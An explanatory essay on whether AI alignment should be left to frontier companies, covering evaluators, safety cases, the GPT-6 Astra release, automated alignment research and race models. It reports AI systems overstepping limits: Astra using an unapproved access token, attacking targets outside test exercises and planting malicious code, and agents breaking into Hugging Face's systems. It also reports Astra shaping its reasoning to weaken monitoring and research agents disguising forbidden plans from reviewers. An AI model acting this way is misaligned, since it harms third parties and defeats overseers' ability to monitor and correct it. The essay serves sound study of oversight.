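# Leaving AI alignment to the companies that build frontier AI: trust, outside verification and control over safety decisions

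## What has been left to the AI companies?

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is one. These companies sell systems that write software, operate computers and work for long stretches without a person guiding each step. Much of the safety testing still happens inside these companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, a news report of November 2026, and they also decide which results are good enough.

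Much of that safety work is alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Failures can look mundane. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed old coding tasks with a new model, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulated workspace. In one task, the user had asked for an investigation of duplicate notifications. Astra went through a running service's settings, took out a secret access token and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat system. The request covered debugging, but nobody had explicitly approved using the token.

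Besides OpenAI, the main developers are Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, also trains its own models, as does Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which makes Grok.

A small number of outside organisations, known as third-party evaluators, test the companies' models or review their safety practices. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, put their number at a few dozen worldwide in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a prominent nonprofit that works with unreleased models. Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage. SecureBio measures what models can do in biology. Gray Swan attacks models to test their safeguards and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Redwood Research studies how people might lose control of AI systems. AVERI, which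 the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, works on standards for audits but does no auditing itself.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside a government department, tests OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards switched off, as it did for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had early access to an OpenAI agent in 2025 and later searched it for security flaws, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), BrainAI Pro's summary of an OpenAI announcement.

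### What the companies write down

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and one of its thresholds is the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways a model can qualify for that level. A model qualifies if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

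A system card is the developer's own report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, published when the model is released. The topics in Astra's card include attempts to trick the model into giving dangerous help, the quality of its health advice, and tests of whether it misreports its own work.

A risk report is a developer's written argument that its current models and practices pose an acceptable risk. It has to include a conclusion, whereas a card can list results without one. Anthropic, for instance, has published risk reports on whether its models might sabotage work.

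A safety case is stricter still. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and the developer bears the burden of proof. To use a model inside the company that made it, for example, the developer might have to establish four claims: training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, hard testing does not bring out subversion, the model has not attempted it in internal use, and monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research has agreed to examine these claims at OpenAI, and Mowshowitz reproduces them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If one claim fails, it is clear which part of the argument is unsupported. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls such documents an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or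 nuclear power will be hard.

### Five functions

Safety work on a frontier model consists of five functions: doing the research, setting the standard of acceptable risk, testing, deciding on release or pause, and informing the public. Frontier developers currently do nearly all of the work in each. The functions have quite different requirements, although they seem to belong together because the same companies perform them.

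Research needs specialist staff, a great deal of computing power and access to unreleased models, so moving it out of the companies would be expensive. Testing also needs access and skill, but much less computing power than training. Setting the standard is a judgement about how much danger people should have to live with, and an engineer at OpenAI has no special authority on that. OpenAI's leaders seem to agree, at least on the question of how far AI should exceed human abilities. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, proposed limits and argued that society should choose where to set them. A release decision needs someone with the power to block the release, while informing the public needs only the facts and the freedom to publish them.

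Ordinary consumer goods already split these roles. Brundage, interviewed in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), gives the example of a vacuum cleaner whose battery an independent laboratory has tested against a safety standard. The roles are partly split in AI too. AISI tests models, and Gray Swan publishes its own results on each new release it measures. OpenAI also showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before releasing GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor. At the government's request, it began the release with a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials.

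### One release: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026.

OpenAI designed Astra's alignment training, from the initial mix of data to the grading in reinforcement learning, where a model's attempts at tasks are scored and training favours what scores well. Models like Astra write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, and monitoring software reads it for signs of misbehaviour. This monitoring works less well if a model can shape its reasoning on request, and OpenAI's researchers were worried to find that Astra did so far more often than earlier models. In tests with passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments), Astra followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it released Astra, and no outside body appears to have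 had the power to insist on an answer first.

OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold and judged that Astra met it. It also wrote the rule that models meeting the threshold must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and judged that Astra's safeguards did. Nobody with a role in this release could impose a different standard, though a legislature could.

*Testing.* OpenAI ran most of the tests, but outsiders also took part. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged 34 times for serious misaligned behaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. AISI placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, with methods that included planting malicious code in simulated open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access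 more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Apollo had three days with the model. NPR reported that SecureBio said publicly it had received four business days, one fewer than agreed, and that under a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

OpenAI did not disclose giving any of these testers a veto over the release. In the card it published on release day, OpenAI noted that AISI was still running follow-up experiments to learn whether Astra attacked outside targets only when it had correctly identified them as simulated. OpenAI launched Astra without waiting for the results, which bear directly on how dangerous the behaviour is.

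*Release or pause.* In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterwards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, disclosed early evidence that Astra might be Critical, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) confirms that OpenAI delayed the release for more safety testing. OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. These were real sacrifices, and OpenAI chose to make them. It also chose to end the delay. It stated that it believed the safeguards were sufficient, but did not name any person or committee behind the decision. The US government might have asked for a change, as it had with GPT-5.6, but that would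 only have been a request.

*Informing the public.* OpenAI wrote both the card and a shorter summary, *Safety overview* (2026). The summary is frank in places, and includes the finding that models of Astra's class could evade monitoring under adversarial conditions. But it calls Astra "better aligned" than its predecessor and omits Apollo's warning, printed in the full card, that the low rates of misbehaviour Apollo saw were not substantial evidence about alignment either way. Six days after release, OpenAI revised the card to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, so people who adopted Astra before then had a less qualified account. Outside testers can correct OpenAI's account by publishing under their own names, as SecureBio did, as far as the terms they have accepted allow.

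### The public as principal

Economists would call this a principal-agent relationship, in which a principal hands a task to an agent who knows more about it. Trouble arises when their interests differ and the principal cannot see how carefully the agent is working. Here the public is the principal, because it bears the risk if a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers or attacks them unprompted. The company is the agent. It has the unreleased models, training records and test results, and it earns money from releasing models.

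Part of the public's difficulty is a lack of information. Kahn observes that consumers, businesses and governments have to trust what the companies say about their tests, since nobody forces the companies to run them or to report them in any set form. Evaluators also lack information. Apollo could not see the chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra's reasoning with that of an older model. InfoCom reported that OpenAI's published figures on the progress of its models came from the company's internal code and that third parties could not verify them.

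The other part is that outsiders cannot see how much effort a company puts into safety. OpenAI says its monitoring of Astra carries a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure, so readers cannot tell whether it spent a tenth of what a more cautious company would have spent or twice as much. Nor can they judge the effort by its results, because a year without a disaster could mean that the safeguards worked, that the model was never inclined to do harm, or that the company was lucky.

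Developers also have trouble knowing how other developers handle safety. According to InfoCom, OpenAI complained that it has to make costly safety choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

The economic model does not fit perfectly, because a patient picks a doctor and can leave, whereas the public did not hire OpenAI and has no contract with it. Many of the people at risk from its models are not its customers. Most of the delegation happened by default, and Brundage says the companies "kind of write their own rules".

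### Three things that trust can mean

People who say they trust or distrust an AI company may be thinking of its intentions, its competence or its promises, and the evidence for each is different.

The Hugging Face break-in shows that a developer can have good intentions and still fail to control its systems. OpenAI was running that test to measure dangerous abilities, as a well-meaning developer should, and its agents broke into another company's systems in the process. The two-week pause afterwards is some evidence of good intentions, but it doesn't show that the next test will stay contained. From this one incident, a reader could reasonably raise their estimate of OpenAI's sincerity and lower their estimate of its control over its own systems.

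Promises are a separate matter because circumstances change. A company can mean what it says in September and do something else in November because competitors have caught up or executives have left. Researchers made roughly that complaint about Altman's pledge to give outside assessors "employee-like access" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Some promises are also too vague to check. In Astra's card, in September, OpenAI promised not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it did not state the limit. The successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on its system card, reports that it was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell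 from the September wording whether that exceeded the limit.

Incompetence and broken promises also need different remedies. Outside testing can reveal incompetence, but it can't make a company keep a promise about what it will do next year. A binding rule can, though it won't make the company's engineers any better at containment.

### No accepted test

Having an outsider measure alignment is harder than having a laboratory test the vacuum cleaner's battery. The laboratory knows what a safe battery is and how to check for one, but alignment has no accepted test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. The voluntary standard that SecureBio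 cited covers conflicts of interest and the conditions of an evaluation, but it has no pass mark for alignment.

Unlike batteries, capable models may behave differently when they are being tested. Evaluators look for "evaluation awareness", meaning passages in a model's reasoning that identify the situation as a test. Apollo found such passages in 50.6% of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, the rate was 9.6% for Astra, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To check whether this explained Astra's better score, OpenAI excluded every case in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness. Astra still drew about 57% fewer serious flags. The check is sensible, but it cannot catch awareness that never appears in the written reasoning.

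The tests do have some value. Mallen also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not cheat on tasks to pursue a long-term goal beyond the task, and Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce counts evaluations among the best evidence the industry has about safety. Still, a public body that took over all testing would start with the same tests, and would have to recruit from a field in which most experts have worked with the companies or know people who do.

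The lack of a test is a weaker reason for leaving companies the other two functions, setting a standard and deciding on release. Both mean choosing how much uncertainty to accept, and a company has no better tool for making that choice than a government would. OpenAI released Astra based partly on evidence from an evaluator who said that three days of testing had not shown much either way.

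## Why leave alignment to the companies that build the systems?

The companies' case for doing alignment work themselves is strongest for research, the part that depends most on having the models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes this case clearly, arguing that someone has to do safety research on frontier models and that this takes an organisation that can both work with large models and put safety first. The arguments for leaving alignment to such organisations vary a lot in quality.

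### Access to models and training

Anthropic gave several reasons for working on the largest models. The problems that worried it most might only arise in systems near human level. Some safety methods only work on large models. One example is debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a person judges. Researchers also need to see how safety methods change as models grow. If future models are very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from large models.

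These are good reasons for alignment researchers to have access to frontier models, but they don't need to work for the companies that sell them. Much of the companies' advantage comes from withholding access. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists what only the companies hold: logs of how people use the models, reports of safety incidents, the data and algorithms for fine-tuning (extra training that shapes a model's behaviour), and internal test results. A company could show any of this to outsiders. Strauss and colleagues think standard monitoring software makes such access increasingly feasible, although companies would probably want legal protection first, since the data could expose them to lawsuits.

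Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that publishing ways to resist attacks can help attackers. They also note that some safety research makes models more capable, so rivals or foreign governments could exploit it. But a company can show something to a vetted researcher without publishing it.

Computing power is harder to share. Training a frontier model costs far more than a university can spend, and a public research programme would need a very large budget. How much this matters depends on the research problem. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers can improve mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model's internal numbers represent, without the largest models.

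The strongest argument for leaving alignment to developers is that they build it into a model during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people compare a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer. An outsider can invent a method like this, but only the developer can put it into the next model's training and fix what breaks. The company keeps that advantage as long as it trains the model, so it is the natural party to carry out alignment training. Judging whether the training worked is a separate job, and people outside the company can also have the skills for it.

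### The specialists and what they study

There are few alignment specialists, and the companies employ many of them. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, roughly 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about six times as many did by 2025. Strauss and colleagues compared 383 safety and reliability papers from five companies with 795 from six US universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities.

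AI safety research outside the companies is growing quickly, though. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 count, used a language model to sort 55,794 papers from three major machine-learning conferences. The model classed 2,328 of them as AI safety, and their share rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text the researchers could retrieve, only 150 had a link to any safety organisation, AI company or funder on their list. The researchers estimate that they missed about a tenth of affiliations, and some of the papers may have little to do with severe risks. Still, most of the growth seems to come from people outside the established groups. The companies do lead in expertise, but they lead because they hire the experts, and other employers could hire them too.

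Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, was about better ways to use human feedback in training. The table compares some of the other topics with the conference count. The categories match only roughly, and the conference papers include some from the companies.

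| Topic | Company papers, 2022–24 (of 80) | Conference papers, 2019–26 (of 2,328) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | 657 (28%) |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 (13%) | 298 (13%) |
| Evaluations for dangerous properties | 9 (11%) | 55 (2%) |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 (1%) | 5 (0.2%) |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | 45 (2%) |
| Control of untrusted AI systems | 0 | 9 (0.4%) |

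To predict which topics companies would go on neglecting, Delaney and colleagues asked whether work on each would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Human feedback does well on this test because it makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive. They expected three topics to do badly:

- *Model organisms* are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, for instance to deceive, so that they can study the behaviour and try to remove it. The work does little for customers and might alarm the public. It could also create legal trouble, because a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if it demonstrably knew about a danger.
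- *Multi-agent safety* concerns harm from interactions between AI systems. When several developers' systems cause an accident together, it is hard to say whom to blame, so each developer has less reason to prevent it.
- *Safety by design* means looking for kinds of AI that are fundamentally safer than today's. It could take many years, and the first results might be less capable than existing products.

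These predictions have held up only in part. Anthropic has since published a study of teams of AI agents, which found that the teams' solutions were more effective but less aligned than those of single agents. The conference count also suggests that commercial incentives are only part of the explanation, because model organisms and control are almost absent from academic conferences too, and academics have no product to protect. Some of that absence is an artefact of counting conference papers, since much safety research appears only in preprints and blog posts. Strauss and colleagues found a similar pattern for harms in everyday use, such as misinformation and bad medical advice. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes areas of this kind. Universities may have published little on these areas partly because they lack the data.

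Published papers are also a poor measure of effort. *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, the LessWrong post that shared the mapping study, describes counting papers as crude because it ignores their quality. Finke (2026), in *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, classified the titles of 378 blog posts and papers from the same three companies and found safety's share rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. Readers replied that he had missed a separate Anthropic blog on alignment. One added that the companies publish too little of their work on frontier models for outsiders to work out the true share.

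### Speed

A company can change its own systems without asking anyone. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some training on its own authority, whereas a regulator would first have had to find out what happened.

Governments can also act quickly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine AI companies. A government can have the legal authority and the information needed to stop a model. The developer's speed matters more for repairs, such as finding out which part of training caused a behaviour, retraining the model or extending a monitor. No outside body could do these in days. The same freedom also lets a company release a model before resolving a safety question,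 as when OpenAI released Astra while still investigating why the model could shape its reasoning on request.

### Setting an example

A safety-minded company at the frontier might also improve how its rivals behave. In 2023 Anthropic hoped that other developers would invest more in alignment work if it made models more valuable. The company also planned to commit publicly to developing models above a certain capability level only if they met safety standards.

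This has partly happened. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs by mid-2024, and Meta and SpaceXAI (then xAI) followed later. It is hard to say how much credit Anthropic deserves, because the Future of Life Institute links the recent round of fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the US and the EU. The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Norms can evidently loosen across the industry as well as tighten, and they don't reach every company. Anthropic earned the highest overall grade in the institute's index, a C+, while SpaceXAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

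The researcher Andy Matuschak, in a page of notes titled *Anthropic*, asks whether other labs would pay any attention to the company's safety work, and why. He also criticises Anthropic's essay for never discussing the incentives of founders, funders and employees, which he expects to push hard towards acceleration. The argument from example is a fair reason to prefer a frontier with Anthropic in it to the same frontier without it, but it gives much less support to letting Anthropic, or any other developer, decide what the norms should be.

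### Safety work that improves the product

Some critics think alignment research at a company mostly helps it build better products, and so brings dangerous systems closer. RLHF is the standard example. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made models much more helpful, which Delaney and colleagues consider its largest benefit. Customers want some of the same things as safety researchers. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that a business buying an AI system needs it to tell staff the truth, particularly when they don't want to hear it.

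Anthropic replied that RLHF was safety research. Later safety methods built on it, including Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a written set of principles. More honest models can also help with alignment research. And if alignment makes models more valuable, developers have a commercial reason to pay for it.

That shows RLHF helped safety, but not that the help was worth any time lost, which nobody has a good way to measure. If companies fund alignment because it sells, they will also tend to underfund the kinds that don't. Delaney and colleagues give the example of curbing a model's tendency to seek power, which could make the model less useful as an autonomous agent.

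Anthropic acknowledged the trade-off and at first made a real sacrifice. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it only for safety research, and did not release it to the public until the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Because of competition, a company now gives up more by delaying a release.

### Handing the research to AI systems

The companies in turn intend to delegate much of alignment research to their own models. In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team announced that it wanted to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Its leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, reasoned that people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so the field needed breakthroughs that AI might help find. The team has since broken up, and Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic.

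The other motive is a shortage of researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they have far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. They gave AI agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and report that the agents outperformed human researchers.

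A broader test followed in August. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered ten common failures, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to reduce it in a small open model with two to seven billion parameters. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. If a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents shared their results and repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

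The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each benchmark:

closed share = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although an ordinary average would give it 53%. This scoring discourages agents from improving results on one benchmark and ignoring the others. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, and they kept one safety benchmark hidden from the agents.

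The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Most of the gains carried over to simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the humans tackled, after 6.4 hours on average. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while each researcher received $150 an hour.

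This comparison favours the agents. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. On deception, Anthropic's own summary gives 85% for the agents and 20% for the humans. But the human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals, while the agents' figure comes from the best method in each run. According to the same summary, the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them. They don't treat it as a direct comparison.

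In another experiment, closer to what the companies have in mind, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That figure deserves some scepticism, because Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score, and production training has to deal with far more than ten failures. Chen and colleagues caution that the finding doesn't directly apply to overall alignment.

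The paper also acknowledges other limits. Its experiments did not test whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, or whether the methods harmed abilities that were not measured. Rare or new failures may have no benchmark for the agents to optimize against. The paper was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the results more fairly.

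### Who checks the automated researchers?

In this study, Opus 4.8 did the research, checked the code in advance and reviewed suspected cheating afterwards. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that random variation would raise the score, but in eight they disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. The true rate could be higher, since a model may miss tricks that seem natural to it. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

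Honest mistakes could be a bigger problem than sabotage. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues (2026), all at AISI, argue that AI systems doing alignment research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment without intending any sabotage. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts can readily verify success, from "fuzzy" ones, which have no clear criterion for success. Some fuzzy tasks are also hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what a set of test results implies about a model's behaviour in the world.

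Training a research agent on human approval makes this worse, since the errors that remain will tend to be ones that people don't notice. Some may also be errors no person would make, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming.

Combining the evidence is difficult even when each study is sound. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it once in 1,000 cases. If they always fail on the same models, all three will miss it once in 10. When copies of one model conduct the studies, their errors are likely to be related because they share training and parameters, so many studies may provide much less evidence than they seem to. Physicists eventually find such errors through later experiments, but an AI company may discover its mistake only after it has deployed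 the model.

Chen and colleagues accept this argument, and chose failures with existing benchmarks partly for that reason. Their success is therefore weak evidence about the harder tasks. One reply is Joe Carlsmith's proposal in *Can we safely automate alignment research* to use agents on measurable work, including work on better ways to evaluate research and detect scheming, before trusting them with more. Carlsmith now works at Anthropic. Chen and colleagues suggest strengthening AI control, an approach associated with Redwood Research that aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, told Transformer that if progress speeds up, "you don't have better options".

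He may be right, but a company would still need a way to decide that a model was ready for the job. Alignment researchers told Transformer that they used no standard test for this and knew of no agreement on what "good enough" would mean.

Outsiders can check part of the August study. Chen and colleagues released their code and benchmarks. A university group could repeat the work on small models at modest cost, but not the experiment on Opus 4.8, because only Anthropic has the early version of that model.

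## Do the companies have reason to be safe enough?

When outsiders cannot check a company's alignment work, they depend on the company having its own reasons to do it well. It has some, because it could lose customers, staff and money after a serious accident. But those reasons can be too weak to make the company as careful as the public needs, even when its managers are honest and worried about the risks.

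### Who would bear the loss

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company can delay a new model to do more safety work. The delay would cost the company $5 billion and cut the chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of harm by 0.1 percentage points. The expected benefit to society is 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion, twice the cost of the delay. But the company can lose at most its entire value, $1 trillion, so its own expected benefit is only 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion. That is less than the $5 billion cost, so the company does not delay.

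Economists call harm to people outside a decision an externality. Here the company would need at least $5 trillion of its own at stake for the delay to pay for itself. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, observers expect Anthropic's planned stock-market listing to value the company at more than $2 trillion. Even at $2 trillion, the delay would be worth only $2 billion to the company.

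The gap between the company's interest and society's depends on the size of the accident. If the harm were $500 billion and courts made the company pay all of it, the delay would be worth $0.5 billion to the company and the same to society, and neither should want it. Their interests differ only over harms that the company could not pay for or would not have to pay for.

Companies can also drift into danger without making any such calculation. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had recorded erosion of the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, and each flight that survived made the erosion look more acceptable. As the launch schedule slipped, the burden of proof shifted, until engineers who wanted to stop a launch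 had to show that it was unsafe. The managers who approved Challenger's final launch believed it was safe.

Barkett and colleagues think AI companies are making the same mistake, because each model they release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for a stricter standard for the next one. Yet even if each release carried a 1% chance of disaster, a company would have about an 82% chance of getting through 20 releases without one. As Barkett and colleagues acknowledge, the three historical cases they chose are all famous failures, so the cases can show how drift happens but not how often it ends badly.

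A well-meaning chief executive might count the whole $10 trillion loss, not just the company's share of it. Even then, the delay helps only if it makes the accident less likely. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the company has spent $5 billion and the public is hardly any safer.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this problem into a simple mathematical model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so adding safety slows a team by the same amount. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

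A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The other important quantity, µ, reflects how much skill matters in the race. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety, but when µ is small, skimping can decide who wins.

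Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has only added a risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when:

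s = µ / (e × n)

If µ is at least *e* × *n*, teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
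| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk. Less obviously, so does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to stay in contention, and when all the capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival does the same to keep its lead.

Extra teams can, however, make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks with safety, and they are less likely to win against many others. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge, as in the lower two rows of the table, although private knowledge is safer when enmity is at its maximum and skill matters more.

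The result about knowledge applies only to knowing how capable the teams are. No team in the model can confirm that its rivals are taking precautions, or make its own caution conditional on theirs, so the result is not evidence against openness about precautions.

The model's results depend heavily on several assumptions. It assumes a single prize, whereas real companies release new AI systems every few months and a company in second place can still earn a lot. It also assumes that all safety work slows a team down, although some of it improves the product. Finally, it includes no regulator or binding agreements, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a solution.

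The assumption about enmity matters most. A team that thought a disaster would kill everyone should mind losing to a rival far less than the disaster, so its *e* should be low. In the version where no team knows any team's capability, including its own, two teams take no risk once *e* falls to µ/2. For the race to be very dangerous, teams must fear losing almost as much as they fear disaster. That is implausible for humanity as a whole but quite possible for a company. A company that would go bankrupt after either a disaster or a rival's victory has an *e* of 1, whatever the disaster does to everyone else, and this externality makes the race more dangerous.

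The New Indian Express describes a newer model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which losing control can harm a player more than winning would benefit it. The model has two players and four possible outcomes. Both may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader may pause while the laggard rushes to catch up. Which outcome occurs depends partly on how bad the players believe a catastrophe would be.

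### What people inside the companies say

Many people in the industry think they are in the third situation, where each would slow down if the others did. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which described each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted to be able to slow down later and were not asking for a slowdown now. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that OpenAI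 and Anthropic welcomed the idea and Meta declined to comment.

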